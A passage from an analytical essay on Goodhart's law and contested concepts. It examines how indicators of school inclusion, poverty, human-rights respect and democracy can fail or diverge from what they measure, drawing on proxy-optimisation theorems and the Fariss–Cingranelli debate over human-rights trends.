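### Extreme cases and open texture

Extremal failure has two causes. One is a model that approximates the relationship well only in ordinary conditions, such as a straight line fitted to a curve that bends outside the data. The other is a real change in the relationship beyond some point. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of instruments that read too low in winds above their design limit, so the usual relationship between measured wind speed and damage no longer holds. The damage itself is still definite in extreme winds, and an engineer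 can assess it by inspecting the roofs.

With moral concepts, the target may also become unclear. Alexander (2018), in *The tails coming apart as metaphor for life*, argues that people who use different models of happiness will disagree about who is happier, especially in extreme cases. He extends this to morality, arguing that utilitarians, religious believers and people who think in terms of duties agree about most common situations but diverge dramatically about imagined worlds with very powerful technology.

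Suppose schools' inclusiveness is normally distributed under each of two conceptions, with a correlation of 0.9 between them, so that defenders of the two conceptions rarely disagree about an ordinary school. Only about half of the schools in the top 1 per cent on one conception are also in the top 1 per cent on the other. If an authority rewards the top 1 per cent on one conception, defenders of the other will dispute about half of its choices.

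Alexander's explanation is that happiness is "an amalgam between a bunch of correlated properties", including positive emotions and a sense of meaning. A reply, *Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"*, disputes the correlation, arguing that the most meaningful life is a constant struggle against adversity, so people give up positive emotion for meaning at every level, not just at the extremes. This is more an observation about heroic lives than evidence about ordinary ones. But if the argument holds for some contested concepts, their conceptions conflict in everyday cases too, and regressional failure with a negative correlation describes them better than extremal failure does.

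In both accounts each party still knows what to say about the extreme case, but sometimes nobody does. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued in 1945 that most empirical concepts have an open texture, meaning that people's rules for using a word do not cover every situation that might arise. He imagined a creature that looked and behaved like a cat but later grew to a gigantic size. Fluent speakers would not know whether to call it a cat, even if they had all the relevant information about it. Waismann distinguished this from ordinary vagueness, which people can reduce by making their rules more precise, because an unforeseen case can always turn up however precise the rules are.

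Suppose the school authority closes all its buildings and teaches every child at home through a single online class. Its placement score rises to 100 per cent, because every disabled pupil is now in the same class as everyone else. This ends separate schooling, as defenders of placement wanted, but they had assumed that pupils who were not separate would be together. Defenders of participation may be equally unsure what counts as taking part in a school's social life when the school has none. Even a careful person whom nobody disagrees with can be unsure how to judge this case.

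This is a problem for the assumption that G has a value in every state. A realist can insist that the online school either is or isn't inclusive, even if no one can work out which. Anyone else should probably say that G is undefined for the online school. The indicator still assigns the school a number, so optimisation can lead the authority into a state where the score is perfect but G has no value. In that case it would be misleading to say that inclusion fell as the score rose. If the parties later agree on how to describe such schools, they will have extended the concept rather than discovered what it already meant.

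### Parts and symptoms

Causal failure occurs when the regulator intervenes in the system instead of only selecting from it. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three kinds of intervention. The regulator can change something that affects both the goal and the metric, such as pupils' general skill at taking tests. Marks in two tests may both rise, but a pupil's mark in one becomes a poorer guide to their mark in the other. The regulator can hold constant a variable that lies between the goal and the metric, so that the metric no longer responds to the goal. Or it can set the metric directly, as when a teacher changes the grades in the register although no pupil has learned more.

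In all of these cases the metric is an effect of the goal, or of something that also affects the goal. Social scientists call an indicator reflective if it is an effect of what it measures. For example, pupils' sense of belonging in their school causes them to report it in a survey. A school that coaches pupils to give this answer has manipulated the metric. A formative indicator, by contrast, is part of what it measures. The usual example is socio-economic status, which researchers put together from income, education and occupation. A woman who loses her job loses status because the job was part of it.

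Whether placement is a formative or reflective indicator depends on the conception of inclusion. Defenders of placement hold that moving a pupil into a mainstream class is part of including her, so on their view an authority that orders schools to move pupils is acting on the target itself. Defenders of participation hold that placement is at most an effect of inclusion. Welcoming schools tend to have more disabled pupils in mainstream classes, but ordering an unwelcoming school to move its pupils won't make it welcoming. Classifying the order as a causal failure therefore requires first choosing between these conceptions.

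Manheim insists that a valid measure needs a causal relationship to the goal. He cites the psychologists Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden, who argued in 2004 that a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. On their account, the attribute causes the score, but Manheim's discussion of incentives concerns causation in the other direction, from the measured behaviour to the goal. In his example, a teacher notices that pupils who ask questions learn more, and so gives marks for asking them. The pupils start to ask questions that get in the way of learning, because asking questions was never enough to produce learning.

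Formative indicators don't fit either account, since a part neither causes the whole nor results from it. On Borsboom's definition they aren't valid measures. This seems too strict, because an authority can count pupils in mainstream classes accurately or inaccurately, and the accuracy matters to people who think placement is part of inclusion. But the definition highlights that when the authority calls the count a measure of inclusion, it assumes inclusion is a single thing that exists apart from the count.

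Formative indicators are also subject to Goodhart's law, but they lack one familiar warning sign. Reflective indicators are symptoms of the same thing and should rise and fall together, so it is worrying when their correlation collapses. Formative indicators are parts of a whole and may have no correlation to begin with. For example, someone can have a good education and a low income without any fault in the data. So if placement and friendship stop rising together, this is evidence against the placement score only for people who regard the score as a symptom.

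Those who regard placement as a part of inclusion have other complaints. Schools can inflate the placement figure by registering more mainstream pupils as disabled, or raise it at the expense of the other parts of inclusion.

### Gaming and sincere disagreement

An adversarial failure requires an agent whose goals differ from the regulator's. In one group of cases, the agent acts first because it knows how the regulator will select. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate this with a regulator whose metric equals its goal plus an error X, and an agent who chooses states according to the product of X and the agent's own goal.

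Suppose the agent is a company that runs schools for profit. If X averages zero over all the ways of running a school, the product has no correlation with profit. But the authority keeps only schools with high scores. X is positive in most of those, so the product tends to be higher where profit is higher. By choosing schools in which profit and error are both high, the company leads the authority to select profitable schools for it.

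In the other group, the regulator rewards the agent for raising the metric, and the agent finds a way to raise it that the regulator hadn't considered. Manheim and Garrabrant call these cases cobra effects. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in India once paid for dead cobras and some people began breeding the snakes. Head teachers who register extra pupils as disabled do much the same.

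People can often recognise this kind of gaming without any score for G. The breeder hides the cobra farm from officials, and the head teacher doesn't want to explain the new registrations at a parents' meeting. Both would stop if the payments stopped. No party to the dispute about inclusion believes that registering a pupil is enough to include her. Fraud is therefore the easiest kind of failure to establish when the target is contested, because intent and concealment are facts about the agent, not about inclusion.

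However, the definition requires only that the agent's goal differs from the regulator's, so it covers conscientious opponents as well as cheats. For example, a head teacher might enrol her deaf pupils in a mainstream class, which the formula rewards, but teach them for most of the day in a separate group that uses sign language. A defender of placement might accuse her of gaming the score. She might reply that the deaf pupils take a real part in school only in that group, and that the authority has replaced inclusion with a number.

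Her motive counts in her favour, but she may well have kept quiet about the group for fear of losing the money. A head teacher who cares only about the budget can quickly learn to talk about participation. The model gives the authority's goal the subscript R, for regulator, and the head teacher's goal the subscript A, for agent. These subscripts mark who chose the indicator and who has to work under it, not whose conception of inclusion is better.

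Agents also cause the other three types of failure when they exploit noise, push the system into extreme states or intervene on the metric, so the difficulties with those types apply here too. Unless there is fraud, an accusation of gaming usually depends on the conception that the two sides dispute.

### What happens to the parts that an indicator omits

So far every verdict except fraud has needed a conception. We may still be able to predict some failures while assuming very little about the conceptions. In 2020 the computer scientists Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved a theorem about things that people value but leave out of a proxy. They had in mind AI systems given an incomplete objective, but the mathematics is general. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth restates and proves the theorem and asks when it is cause for concern.

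In their model, a state of the world is a list of features, each with a numerical value and a lowest possible value. A cost function determines which states are feasible, and raising any feature increases the cost. The proxy depends on some of the features and rises with each of them. According to the theorem, if an optimiser approaches a feasible state that maximises the proxy, every feature the proxy omits is at its lowest possible value in that state.

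The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a school system has reached the highest placement score it can afford but still provides some support above the minimum. It could cut support slightly, which would save money without changing the placement score, because the score doesn't depend on support. It could then spend the savings on moving more pupils, which would raise the score. So the original score wasn't the highest the system could afford.

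This proof doesn't refer to the true goal, so defenders of placement and defenders of participation can both accept it, as long as they agree on what the features are and what they cost. But two of its assumptions are open to question.

One is that cutting an omitted feature always frees resources. Some disabled pupils could not stay in a mainstream class without assistants, so an authority that dismissed its assistants would find it harder to raise placement. The indicator then gives the authority a reason to keep support, but only enough to keep pupils in the room.

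The theorem's other assumption is that the indicator leaves something out. An index that combined placement, participation and support would omit none of the three, so the theorem would not predict that any of them falls to its minimum. The theorem is therefore relevant to disputes about what an indicator omits, but not to any remaining dispute about how much each part should count.

It is also a long-run result. It does not show how quickly the omitted features fall, or whether they fall at all at first, so an authority that stops early enough may never see the effect.

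### Neth's three conditions

Driving a feature to its minimum is not necessarily bad, since the feature might not matter much or its minimum might be quite acceptable. Neth gives an example with two features, happiness and beauty, whose sum is the true value. Nobody can measure beauty, so people maximise happiness alone. The constraint is that 2^happiness + 2^beauty is at most 20, and neither feature can go below 0. The best possible state has about 3.32 of each, but maximising happiness gives about 4.25 of it and no beauty. People who began with 3 of each fall from a total of 6 to 4.25, while people who began with 2 of each gain slightly, from 4 to 4.25.

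The theorem implies failure only when combined with a further condition. Neth discusses three such conditions, which differ in how much they require of the true value function.

| Condition | What it requires | What must be fixed about value |
|---|---|---|
| Compactness | For every level of value, the states that reach that level and satisfy the cost limit form a closed and bounded set | Numbers, up to a choice of unit and zero point |
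| Minimal Balance | In every best affordable state, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum | Only which affordable states are best |
| Actual Balance | Some omitted feature is now above its minimum, and every affordable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present | An order of states, which may be incomplete |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a condition called compactness. Roughly, it means that no one can keep moving in one direction without eventually exceeding the resource limit or falling below the chosen level of value. The features' lowest possible values are not considered when checking this condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that when it holds, optimising any proxy eventually pushes true value down to any given level, provided some feature omitted from the proxy can fall low enough.

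Neth objects that it may not be able to fall that low. Compactness holds in the example of happiness and beauty, yet people who start with 2 of each still end up better off. He adds that Compactness excludes every value function with a lower limit, although proxies can plainly fail even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. Compactness also requires the kind of scale used for temperature, where the units and zero are arbitrary but differences are meaningful. Few people in a dispute about dignity would claim to have such a scale.

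Minimal Balance requires much less. It implies that the state with the highest score is not the best one, but it leaves open whether that state is better or worse than the present. An authority could accept this criticism and carry on, as long as the schools were improving.

Actual Balance does support a comparison with the present. One of Neth's examples is a university department that maximises its number of publications. If its papers are now above minimal significance, and no number of publications could make up for papers of minimal significance, then maximising the count will eventually leave the department's research worse than it is now. This conclusion doesn't require a measure of how much worse. Actual Balance depends only on the order of the numbers, and it allows some pairs of states to be unranked, so it is compatible with Sen's partial rankings.

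Neth considers one true value function at a time, but his result has a consequence for contested concepts that he doesn't draw. Suppose every conception in a dispute satisfies Actual Balance for the same indicator, perhaps because of different omitted features, such as participation for one party and support for another. The theorem predicts that both features will fall to their minimum. Each party will then judge the final state to be worse than the present by its own standard. This is failure on every conception, even if the parties don't share weights, a scale or a ranking.

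The conclusion would follow from an even weaker assumption, that every party prefers the present to the state that optimisation is leading to. In that state, placement is as high as the authority can afford, and participation and support are as low as they can go. An analyst can describe this state to each party and ask whether they would accept it.

In the earlier calculation with three parts of inclusion, whether the indicator fails on every conception depends on the budget. Every party valued the starting position at 50. If the authority can afford to raise placement to 80 with the other parts at 0, the party that cares most about placement values the result at 0.6 × 80 = 48, and everyone else values it at less. The indicator will then eventually fail on every conception. This time even the deaf pupils who gave placement a weight of −0.2 agree, since their total falls from 50 to −16. But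 if the authority can afford a placement score of 100, the party that cares most about placement values the result at 60 and welcomes it.

A single party can always prevent unanimity. Someone who would not give up any placement for more support would choose the highest possible placement, whatever else was lost. Actual Balance requires only a ranking, not weights, so an analyst can at least include this view and see that it fails the condition. The result therefore holds only for disputes in which every party values something that the indicator omits, and values it enough not to give it up for a higher score.

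### How bad it gets depends on rare errors

None of these conditions shows how severe the failure becomes, or how much an indicator can be optimised before it fails. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied this question with the model M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy between them. They examined how the correlation between M and G among the top fraction of cases by M changes as that fraction shrinks.

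The answer depends on the tail of the discrepancy, or how often very large errors occur. If both G and ξ are normally distributed, the correlation falls towards zero, but extremely slowly. If G lies between 0 and 1 and ξ follows a power law, stricter selection improves the goal at first and later harms it, until the selected cases are no better on average than cases chosen at random. Under a power law, enormous values are rare, but far more common than under a normal distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless and strong when it is harmful.

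The harm arises because a power-law error that exceeds a large number is expected to exceed it by a wide margin, and the larger the number, the wider the margin. Suppose a case must score at least 10 to pass. A case with G = 1 then needs an error of at least 9, and a case with G = 0 needs an error of at least 10. For a power law with exponent 4, the expected scores of such cases, given that they pass, are 14.5 and 15, so among the cases that pass, the worse ones tend to score higher.

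When errors are heavy-tailed, even a high correlation between M and G may not give enough protection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that with a correlation of 0.9, selecting anything narrower than the top 49 per cent can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

They also simulated an algorithm that recommends content to a user whose tastes shift towards what the user has already seen. The measure underestimated this shift, but its correlation with the goal was still 0.8. Across 100,000 draws of the algorithm's one adjustable setting, the highest goal score was 56,539, but the setting that scored highest on the measure had a goal score of 986.

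To find out which case applies, an analyst has to know how the largest discrepancies behave. A discrepancy is M minus G, so the analyst needs values of G for the rare cases in which the indicator is most misleading. El-Mhamdi and Hoang concede that people have no reliable way to compute what a society really wants, and may never have one. When the target is contested, each conception of it also has its own discrepancy. The placement score might contain only small clerical errors as a measure of placement, yet be disastrously wrong about participation in a few schools. Strict selection by that score would then be safe for the party that defines the target as placement but harmful to the party that defines it as participation.

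Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. That assumption is rarely plausible in disputes about inclusion, because a party's errors include other people's aims. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that when the goal and the discrepancy are jointly normal, and the goal varies more than the discrepancy, optimising M raises G without limit even though the correlation between M and G disappears. They call this the benign case.

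The requirement that the goal should vary more matters. In the earlier example, where placement and participation had a correlation of −0.5, participation had a variance of 1 and its discrepancy from the indicator had a variance of 4. Every extra point on the indicator lowered expected participation by a quarter of a point. All the distributions were normal, so there were no rare, enormous errors, but that did not help the defenders of participation.

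Heavier tails are also not always more dangerous when the errors depend on the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the largest errors occur where the goal is lowest. As M rises, the expected value of the goal falls to its minimum, and it falls faster when the errors have a lighter tail. So an analyst who somehow knew the tail would still need to know how the errors depend on the goal.

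They admit that in practice people have access to neither the goal nor the discrepancy. They suggest combining several metrics of the same goal so that the errors partly cancel out. For example, a school authority could reduce the effect of clerical errors by averaging its placement score with a survey of pupils' friendships. But a simple average gives placement and friendship equal weight, which a defender of either conception may reject.

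## Can a gap between indicator and concept be detected without ground truth?

El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results depend on the largest discrepancies between a measure and its goal, which nobody can observe when the goal has no agreed score. Psychologists have long had a similar problem. They cannot check an intelligence test against people's true intelligence, so they look for indirect signs of construct validity, the degree to which evidence supports reading an indicator as a measure of a given concept. Political scientists and economists have borrowed these methods to study democracy, poverty and human rights. Each method can expose a possible gap between indicator and concept, but only by assuming something about the concept that the parties to a dispute may not all accept.

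### Agreement, prediction and agreed cases

A school authority that scores inclusion by placement could also ask disabled pupils whom they eat lunch with. If few eat alone in the schools with high placement scores, this is some evidence that both indicators track inclusion. If the two diverge, at least one may be failing to track it. The test is useful only to people who regard both indicators as signs of inclusion rather than parts of it.

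Indicators of the same concept can diverge widely. Stanford University's *Study reveals significant discrepancies in common poverty measurement approaches* describes an analysis of household surveys in sub-Saharan Africa in which common methods gave vastly different answers about who is poor. This should worry an aid agency that uses one of these methods to decide whom to help, but the agency can't work out from the disagreement alone which method to drop.

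Agreement can also mislead, because two indicators may share a source of error. Suppose each of two scores is the sum of three independent quantities, each with a variance of 1: a school's true inclusion, an error common to both scores, and an error specific to that score. The correlation between the scores is then 2/3, but it would still be 1/2 if every school were equally inclusive.

A researcher can also test an indicator against a hypothesis they already trust. For example, if included pupils miss fewer days of school, absences should fall where the inclusion score rises. If they don't, either the score is flawed or the hypothesis is wrong, and the researcher can blame the score only by assuming the hypothesis is true. In a dispute about inclusion, only one side may accept that hypothesis. Defenders of participation expect a pupil who has friends at school to attend more often, while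 a defender of placement may think a pupil can be included in a school she dislikes.

On the exemplar-based reading of failure, we should check an indicator against cases the parties agree on. This requires less theory because it assumes only that they agree on those cases for compatible reasons.

The most elaborate method is a latent-variable model, which uses several indicators to infer a quantity that nobody observes directly. The model estimates how closely each indicator follows this latent variable, so it can reveal an indicator that doesn't vary with the others. Statisticians usually assume that a single latent variable influences all the indicators and that nothing else connects them, which is a lot to assume when people dispute the concept's parts. The assumption implies that, of two equally inclusive schools, the one with the higher placement score is no more likely to have pupils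 with friends.

### Normative validity

Most of these tests compare data with other data. Maia (2023), in *Normative validity*, calls this evidence data-driven and contrasts it with evidence about values. A measure has normative validity if it adequately captures the moral and political aspects of its concept. The philosopher Anna Alexandrova introduced the term in her work on wellbeing, and Maia applies it to poverty. Poverty is a thick concept, since many researchers hold that calling people poor is saying that their deprivation is unacceptable.

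Evidence of normative validity consists of arguments, and sometimes proofs. Suppose four of ten people have incomes below a poverty line of 10. Two have 9 and two have 3. A government has 2 to spend, and can give 1 each to the two people nearest the line or 1 each to the two poorest. Three poverty indices rank these options differently. The headcount is the share of people below the line. The average gap is everyone's average shortfall as a fraction of the line, counting people above the line as zero. The squared gap squares each person's fraction before averaging, which gives more weight to the very poor.

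| | Headcount | Average gap | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any payment | 40% | 0.16 | 0.100 |
| After paying the two people on 9 | 20% | 0.14 | 0.098 |
| After paying the two people on 3 | 40% | 0.14 | 0.074 |

An official who has to reduce the number of people in poverty does best by giving money to the poor people who need it least. If the target is the average poverty gap, it makes no difference which poor people get the money. The official does best by giving it to the poorest only if the target is the squared gap.

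Economists state the underlying principles as axioms. One requires poverty to rise when a poor person loses income. The headcount violates it, because it stays at 40 per cent when a poor person's income falls from 3 to 1. Another requires poverty to fall when money passes from a less poor person to a poorer one, and the average gap violates that. Proving these violations doesn't require a true score for poverty. But the proofs will persuade only people who accept the axioms. Someone who thinks poverty means lacking a fixed minimum can reply that a person either has the minimum or doesn't.

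The British sociologist Peter Townsend wanted to rely on such judgments as little as possible. He looked for an income below which deprivation increases abruptly, and proposed to draw the poverty line there. Maia contrasts his approach with that of Amartya Sen, who chose measures based on the principles they satisfy.

The two approaches came into conflict over a poverty index for Latin America that Maria Santos and Pablo Villatoro designed. It has 13 indicators in five dimensions: housing, basic services, living standard, education, and employment and social protection. Héctor Catalán and David Gordon tested it in *The Importance of Reliability and Construct Validity in Multidimensional Poverty Measurement* (2019). Like Townsend, they treat deprivations as symptoms of an underlying condition, so they expect the deprivations to be correlated. They found the index statistically inconsistent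 by this standard.

But Santos and Villatoro drew on the capability approach, which judges people's lives by what they are able to do and be, so they would count a lack of schooling as part of being poor whether or not it correlates with bad housing. When Catalán and Gordon call the index invalid, they therefore rely on a view of what poverty is. Maia thinks the kind of validity that matters depends on the purpose. A ministry that wants to predict who will benefit from a programme may prefer the symptoms, while one that must decide what its citizens are owed needs to include every deprivation that counts.

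For normative validity, Maia asks researchers to show where value judgments enter a measure and to defend them against alternatives. He doesn't require the judgments to be correct, because that would make measurement depend on unresolved moral questions. The weakness is that a measure built on bad values could pass if its designers were open and articulate about them. The economist Olivier Sterck supports a new poverty measure differently, with a survey experiment in which it matched how a majority of experts and members of the public think about poverty. That is good evidence about how most people use the word, but if poverty is a contested concept, the minority may be using it properly too.

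A normative test can still detect a measure that contradicts its own stated concept. Maia cites Chamberlain's objection to the global Multidimensional Poverty Index. Its designers want it to rank everyone, so it must let gains in education offset losses in health. On Chamberlain's reading, the capability approach that inspired the index doesn't allow this and permits only a partial ordering. If he is right, the index fails by its designers' standard, and he can show this without proposing a better definition of poverty.

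### Human-rights scores that did not rise

*Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time* (Fariss 2014) uses a latent-variable model to estimate whether governments treat people better than they once did. It covers physical integrity rights, which governments violate when they imprison people for political reasons, torture or kill them, or make them disappear. Two widely used indices score countries on these abuses. The Political Terror Scale, which begins in 1976, runs from 1 to 5. The CIRI index, which begins in 1981, scores each of four abuses from 0 (frequent) to 2 (none). The world average on both indices had hardly changed by 2010.

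Many scholars found this puzzling because, as Arnon, Haschke and Park (2022) point out in *The Right Accounting of Wrongs*, earlier research had linked respect for human rights to democracy and economic development, both of which had spread. As usual with the test by predicted relations, the fault could lie in the scores or in the hypothesis. The agreement between the two indices doesn't help much to settle which, because researchers derive both from the same annual reports by Amnesty International and the US State Department.

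Fariss argues that monitors have come to look harder for abuse, look in more places and classify more acts as abuse, so a government has to behave better than before to get the same score. The State Department's section on torture in Guatemala grew from 329 words in 1981 to 562 in 1991 and 3,669 in 2001. CIRI's coders recorded frequent torture in 1981, some torture in 1991 and frequent torture again in 2001. The change from 1991 to 2001 could mean that torture increased, or only that the State Department knew more about it and wrote more down.

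To separate the two explanations, Fariss combined 13 indicators in a model covering 1949 to 2010, with 9,267 observations, each of one country in one year. Eight indicators come from the annual reports. The other five come from historical and news sources and record whether a country had an extreme event, such as genocide, mass repression or political executions, in a given year.

In simplified form, the model gives the probability that a country receives the worst score for torture in year t as

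P(worst score) = F(α_t − βθ), where F(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

Here θ is the country's latent respect for human rights in that year, and β is how strongly the torture score depends on it. The threshold α_t represents the monitors' standard. A higher threshold makes the worst score more likely for the same conduct.

If β is 1 and both θ and α_t are 0, the country has a 50 per cent chance of the worst score. If its respect for human rights (θ) rises to 1 and the threshold (α_t) stays at 0, the chance falls to 27 per cent. But if both rise to 1, the chance remains 50 per cent, so the scores don't reflect the improvement.

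Fariss let the thresholds for the eight report-based indicators vary from year to year and kept those for the five event-based ones constant. He gives two reasons for trusting the records of extreme events over time. Their compilers revise old entries when new evidence appears, whereas nobody updates old annual reports, and mass killings are easier to identify than torture. In this model, the average level of respect falls until the late 1970s and then improves, while in a second model with constant thresholds for all the indicators, it stays roughly flat.

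The model with changing standards also fits the data better. Fariss compared the two models by the deviance information criterion, which penalises complexity and is lower for better models. It was 53,706 with changing standards and 55,027 without, a difference of 1,321, and statisticians often treat a difference of 10 as substantial. Contrary to earlier findings, the new scores have a positive relationship with ratification of the UN Convention Against Torture. This may count as support for the scores only to someone who already believes that the treaty works.

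### Random numbers and the same trend

David Cingranelli helped create the CIRI index, whose flat trend Fariss attributed to changing reports. Cingranelli and Filippov (2018) argued in *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?* that Fariss's model gives great weight to rare mass killings and little to common abuses such as torture and political imprisonment. They replaced the values of all the indicators of common abuses with random numbers, reran the model and got an "identical improving trend". When they relaxed Fariss's assumptions so that all the indicators could have a similar effect, they found no improvement.

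*Online Appendix for Are Human Rights Practices Improving?* describes several methods for producing the random numbers. One made every possible score equally likely, and another kept how often each country actually received each score but scrambled the order in time. All the methods gave similar trends. The five indicators of extreme events alone also gave trends like Fariss's for many individual countries.

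The equation above helps to explain why. Suppose that in one year θ rises by 1 in every country and each report-based threshold rises by its own β. The rise in each threshold cancels the rise in βθ, so the probability of every report-based score stays the same. The model therefore cannot use the reports to distinguish a year of general improvement from a year of stricter standards. To tell them apart, it has only the event-based indicators and an assumption that values usually change little from one year to the next. Only two of the five event-based indicators have any data from 1989 on. One covers genocides and attempts to destroy political groups, and the other covers cases in which a government killed more than 25 noncombatants.

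Cingranelli and Filippov are right about where the trend comes from, but this doesn't show that the trend is false. Fariss had already said that the annual reports are useful for comparing countries in the same year and misleading for comparing one year with another. If he is right, a good model should ignore the reports' trend, and replacing them with random numbers should make little difference to the average. Cingranelli and Filippov's own result has the same limitation in reverse, because the reports can influence the trend only if the standard behind them is at least partly comparable over time, which Fariss denies.

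They also projected the scores to 2050, using random numbers for the common abuses. The average score rose strongly if mass killings kept repeating their pattern of 2001 to 2010, and did not rise if they repeated their pattern of the 1980s. In this model, a world that tortured many more people could appear to be improving for decades, as long as governments committed few massacres.

### Monitors or coders

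Fariss (2019), in *Yes, Human Rights Practices Are Improving Over Time*, replied that Cingranelli and Filippov had looked for a changing standard among the academics who turn published reports into scores, but that the standard changes earlier, when monitoring organisations write the reports. If so, a coder could apply the same rules for 30 years and still produce scores that aren't comparable. Fariss adds that simulations support his conclusion, as do further models that treat time in a more meaningful way. Simulations can show that a model recovers an improvement when its assumptions hold, but not whether those assumptions hold for real governments.

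In the *Supplementary Appendix* to his reply, Fariss denies that he gave mass killings extra weight. In models of this kind, an indicator's weight is its slope, β. A country one unit above an indicator's halfway point has a 73 per cent chance of the better result if β is 1 and an over 99.9 per cent chance if β is 9, so the indicator with the higher β places countries much more precisely. Fariss is right that he didn't set the weights by hand, and his two models differ only in the thresholds. But the objection remains, because letting the thresholds of the report-based indicators vary over time removes nearly all their influence on the average trend, whatever their weights.

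Arnon and colleagues tested where the bias enters. They trained a machine-learning system on the text of the annual reports and the coders' scores, and found substantial evidence that the translation of text into scores had changed over time. They also ran an experiment with the coders of the Political Terror Scale. If someone rescores an old report under the same rules and the score differs, the difference must come from the coders or their circumstances. They found no evidence of such coder bias and concluded, by elimination, that the bias comes from monitoring and reporting.

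This supports Fariss on an important point, and is more persuasive because Haschke had earlier doubted that human rights had improved much. But the test concerns how scores and reports are made. Arnon and colleagues accept that nobody can observe every violation, so they could not compare the reports with the abuses that occurred. As of 2022, there was good evidence that the scores were biased over time, but the size of any improvement was still unsettled.

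### What "respect for human rights" includes

Part of this dispute is empirical. When monitors look harder or in more places, they find abuses that earlier monitors would have missed. If a historian discovers a prison where the police tortured people in 1981, everyone can agree that the country's score for 1981 was too good. Researchers can look for such evidence in archives and trials, whatever their conception of human rights.

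Monitors may also broaden what they classify as abuse. In *Selmouni v. France* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights held that it could in future classify as torture some acts it had earlier called inhuman and degrading treatment. The Court was revising what counts as torture, and new facts about old cases could not show whether the revision was right.

Whether reported torture falls, stays level or rises can depend on which acts are counted. Suppose that in 1981 a country's police subjected 100 prisoners to electric shocks and beat another 300, and that in 2001 they used shocks on 20 and beat another 380. If only shocks count as torture, it fell by 80 per cent. If beatings count too, it stayed at 400 prisoners. If monitors counted only shocks in 1981 but both in 2001, the reported figure rose from 100 to 400.

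Fariss is right that the last comparison is a poor guide to change, because it applies different standards to the two years. But an analyst who uses one standard for both years still has to choose which, and here the choice determines whether there was any improvement. Gallie's claim that contested concepts are open also partly supports the monitors. A country that has acquired trained police and independent courts since 1981 has less excuse for beating prisoners, so it may deserve a worse score for the same conduct. That score measures how far the government falls short of what people can now expect of it, which readers can reasonably want to know.

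Another conceptual question is whether mass killing and torture belong on one scale. Suppose that governments commit fewer massacres but torture as many people as before. Fariss's model would attribute both facts to a rise in general respect for human rights and a stricter standard for torture, because it assumes that all the indicators reflect one quantity. He argues that the flat trend could be real only if the people who record mass killings had become steadily more lenient. This overlooks the possibility that mass killing declined while torture did not. He got the same overall result from versions of the model that allow other relationships between different abuses in the same country and year, but those versions don't settle how much each kind of abuse should count.

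Sen's partial orderings suggest the more modest approach of looking at each abuse separately. Fariss's appendix shows that the average CIRI scores for political imprisonment and disappearance improved even without correction, while the score for extrajudicial killing was flat from 1981 to 2011. The improvement for political imprisonment is especially useful. Documenting it was Amnesty's original mission, which gives some reason to think that the standard for it changed less, and Fariss's model shows no trend in that standard. If massacres and political imprisonment became rarer and no other abuse became more common, respect for human rights improved on every conception that gives them some weight. If torture increased, people who care most about torture can reasonably disagree. The scores can't show which happened, because the standard for torture, among other abuses, probably changed.

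### Scores for democracy

Political scientists disagree about whether the world has recently become less democratic, a trend known as democratic backsliding. In 2024 Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued that indicators requiring little judgment, such as how well governing parties do in elections, showed little global decline over the previous decade, although scores based on experts' opinions had fallen. They suggested that the experts might have become more pessimistic, but couldn't rule out that democracy had declined in ways that only expert judgment can detect. Carl Henrik Knutsen and colleagues replied that Little and Meng's indicators leave out much of what democracy includes, and they found little sign of a growing bias among experts.

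Researchers could test whether experts have become gloomier by asking them to score the same imaginary country in different years. But whether election results are a sufficient measure depends on one's conception of democracy. In *Recentring the demos in the measurement of democracy*, Shah, who leads the democracy assessment team at the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA, repeats Adam Przeworski's warning that scores from expert coders may measure little except the experts' biases. She also thinks that existing indices share a preference for liberal democracy, and she would rather measure whether minorities and disabled people can vote in practice than whether the law gives them the right. If the indices do share that preference, agreement among them is weak evidence that they measure democracy accurately.

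Both disputes concern whether an indicator registers change over time. Neither tests whether people made it less reliable by trying to raise it, though governments do react to monitoring. Fariss mentions that the authorities in the Philippines began to make opponents disappear in order to avoid scrutiny of other abuses. Someone who tracked only the scrutinised abuses could have mistaken the shift for progress. But a change in what governments do and a change in what monitors record can affect a score in the same way, so neither dispute shows how much of the trend is due to governments managing their reputations.

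### Gaming, divergence and misjudged cases

An analyst can detect some problems even if nobody ever agrees on the target. To look for gaming, the school authority can compare its number of pupils registered as disabled with that of a neighbouring authority that pays nothing for placement. If registrations jump only where schools profit from them, auditors should read the files, because the money might simply have led schools to identify pupils whose needs they had overlooked. The auditors can check whether the newly registered pupils have a disability and whether they received any help, and both sides of the dispute about inclusion can accept what they find.

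The authority can also detect divergence between two indicators if it starts collecting the second before it pays schools for the first, and never pays for the second. Suppose placement and the lunch survey rose and fell together for years, but after the payments began, placement went up while more disabled pupils ate alone. The relationship has changed, and the timing suggests that the payments are the cause. Defenders of placement may still regard the result as progress with an unfortunate side effect. In the human-rights case, report-based and event-based indicators gave different results, and researchers were still arguing eight years later about what the difference meant.

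Finally, an analyst can look for clear cases that the indicator misclassifies. Before the payments begin, the two sides could list pupils they agree are included and pupils they agree are excluded, then check how the formula classifies them. If it counts a boy who sits alone in an empty office next to his mainstream class as included, both sides can see the error without a definition of inclusion. The authority should repeat the check with new pupils each year, because a school that knows who is on the list can look after those pupils and neglect the others.

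## Do definitions drift towards whatever is measured?

A list of clear cases can expose a bad formula only if people still judge the cases as they did when they drew up the list. Suppose that after ten years of placement scores, officials look again at the boy who sits alone in an empty office next to his mainstream class. His name is on the class register, so they now see nothing wrong. Their judgment matches the formula's result, so checking the formula against his case reveals no error.

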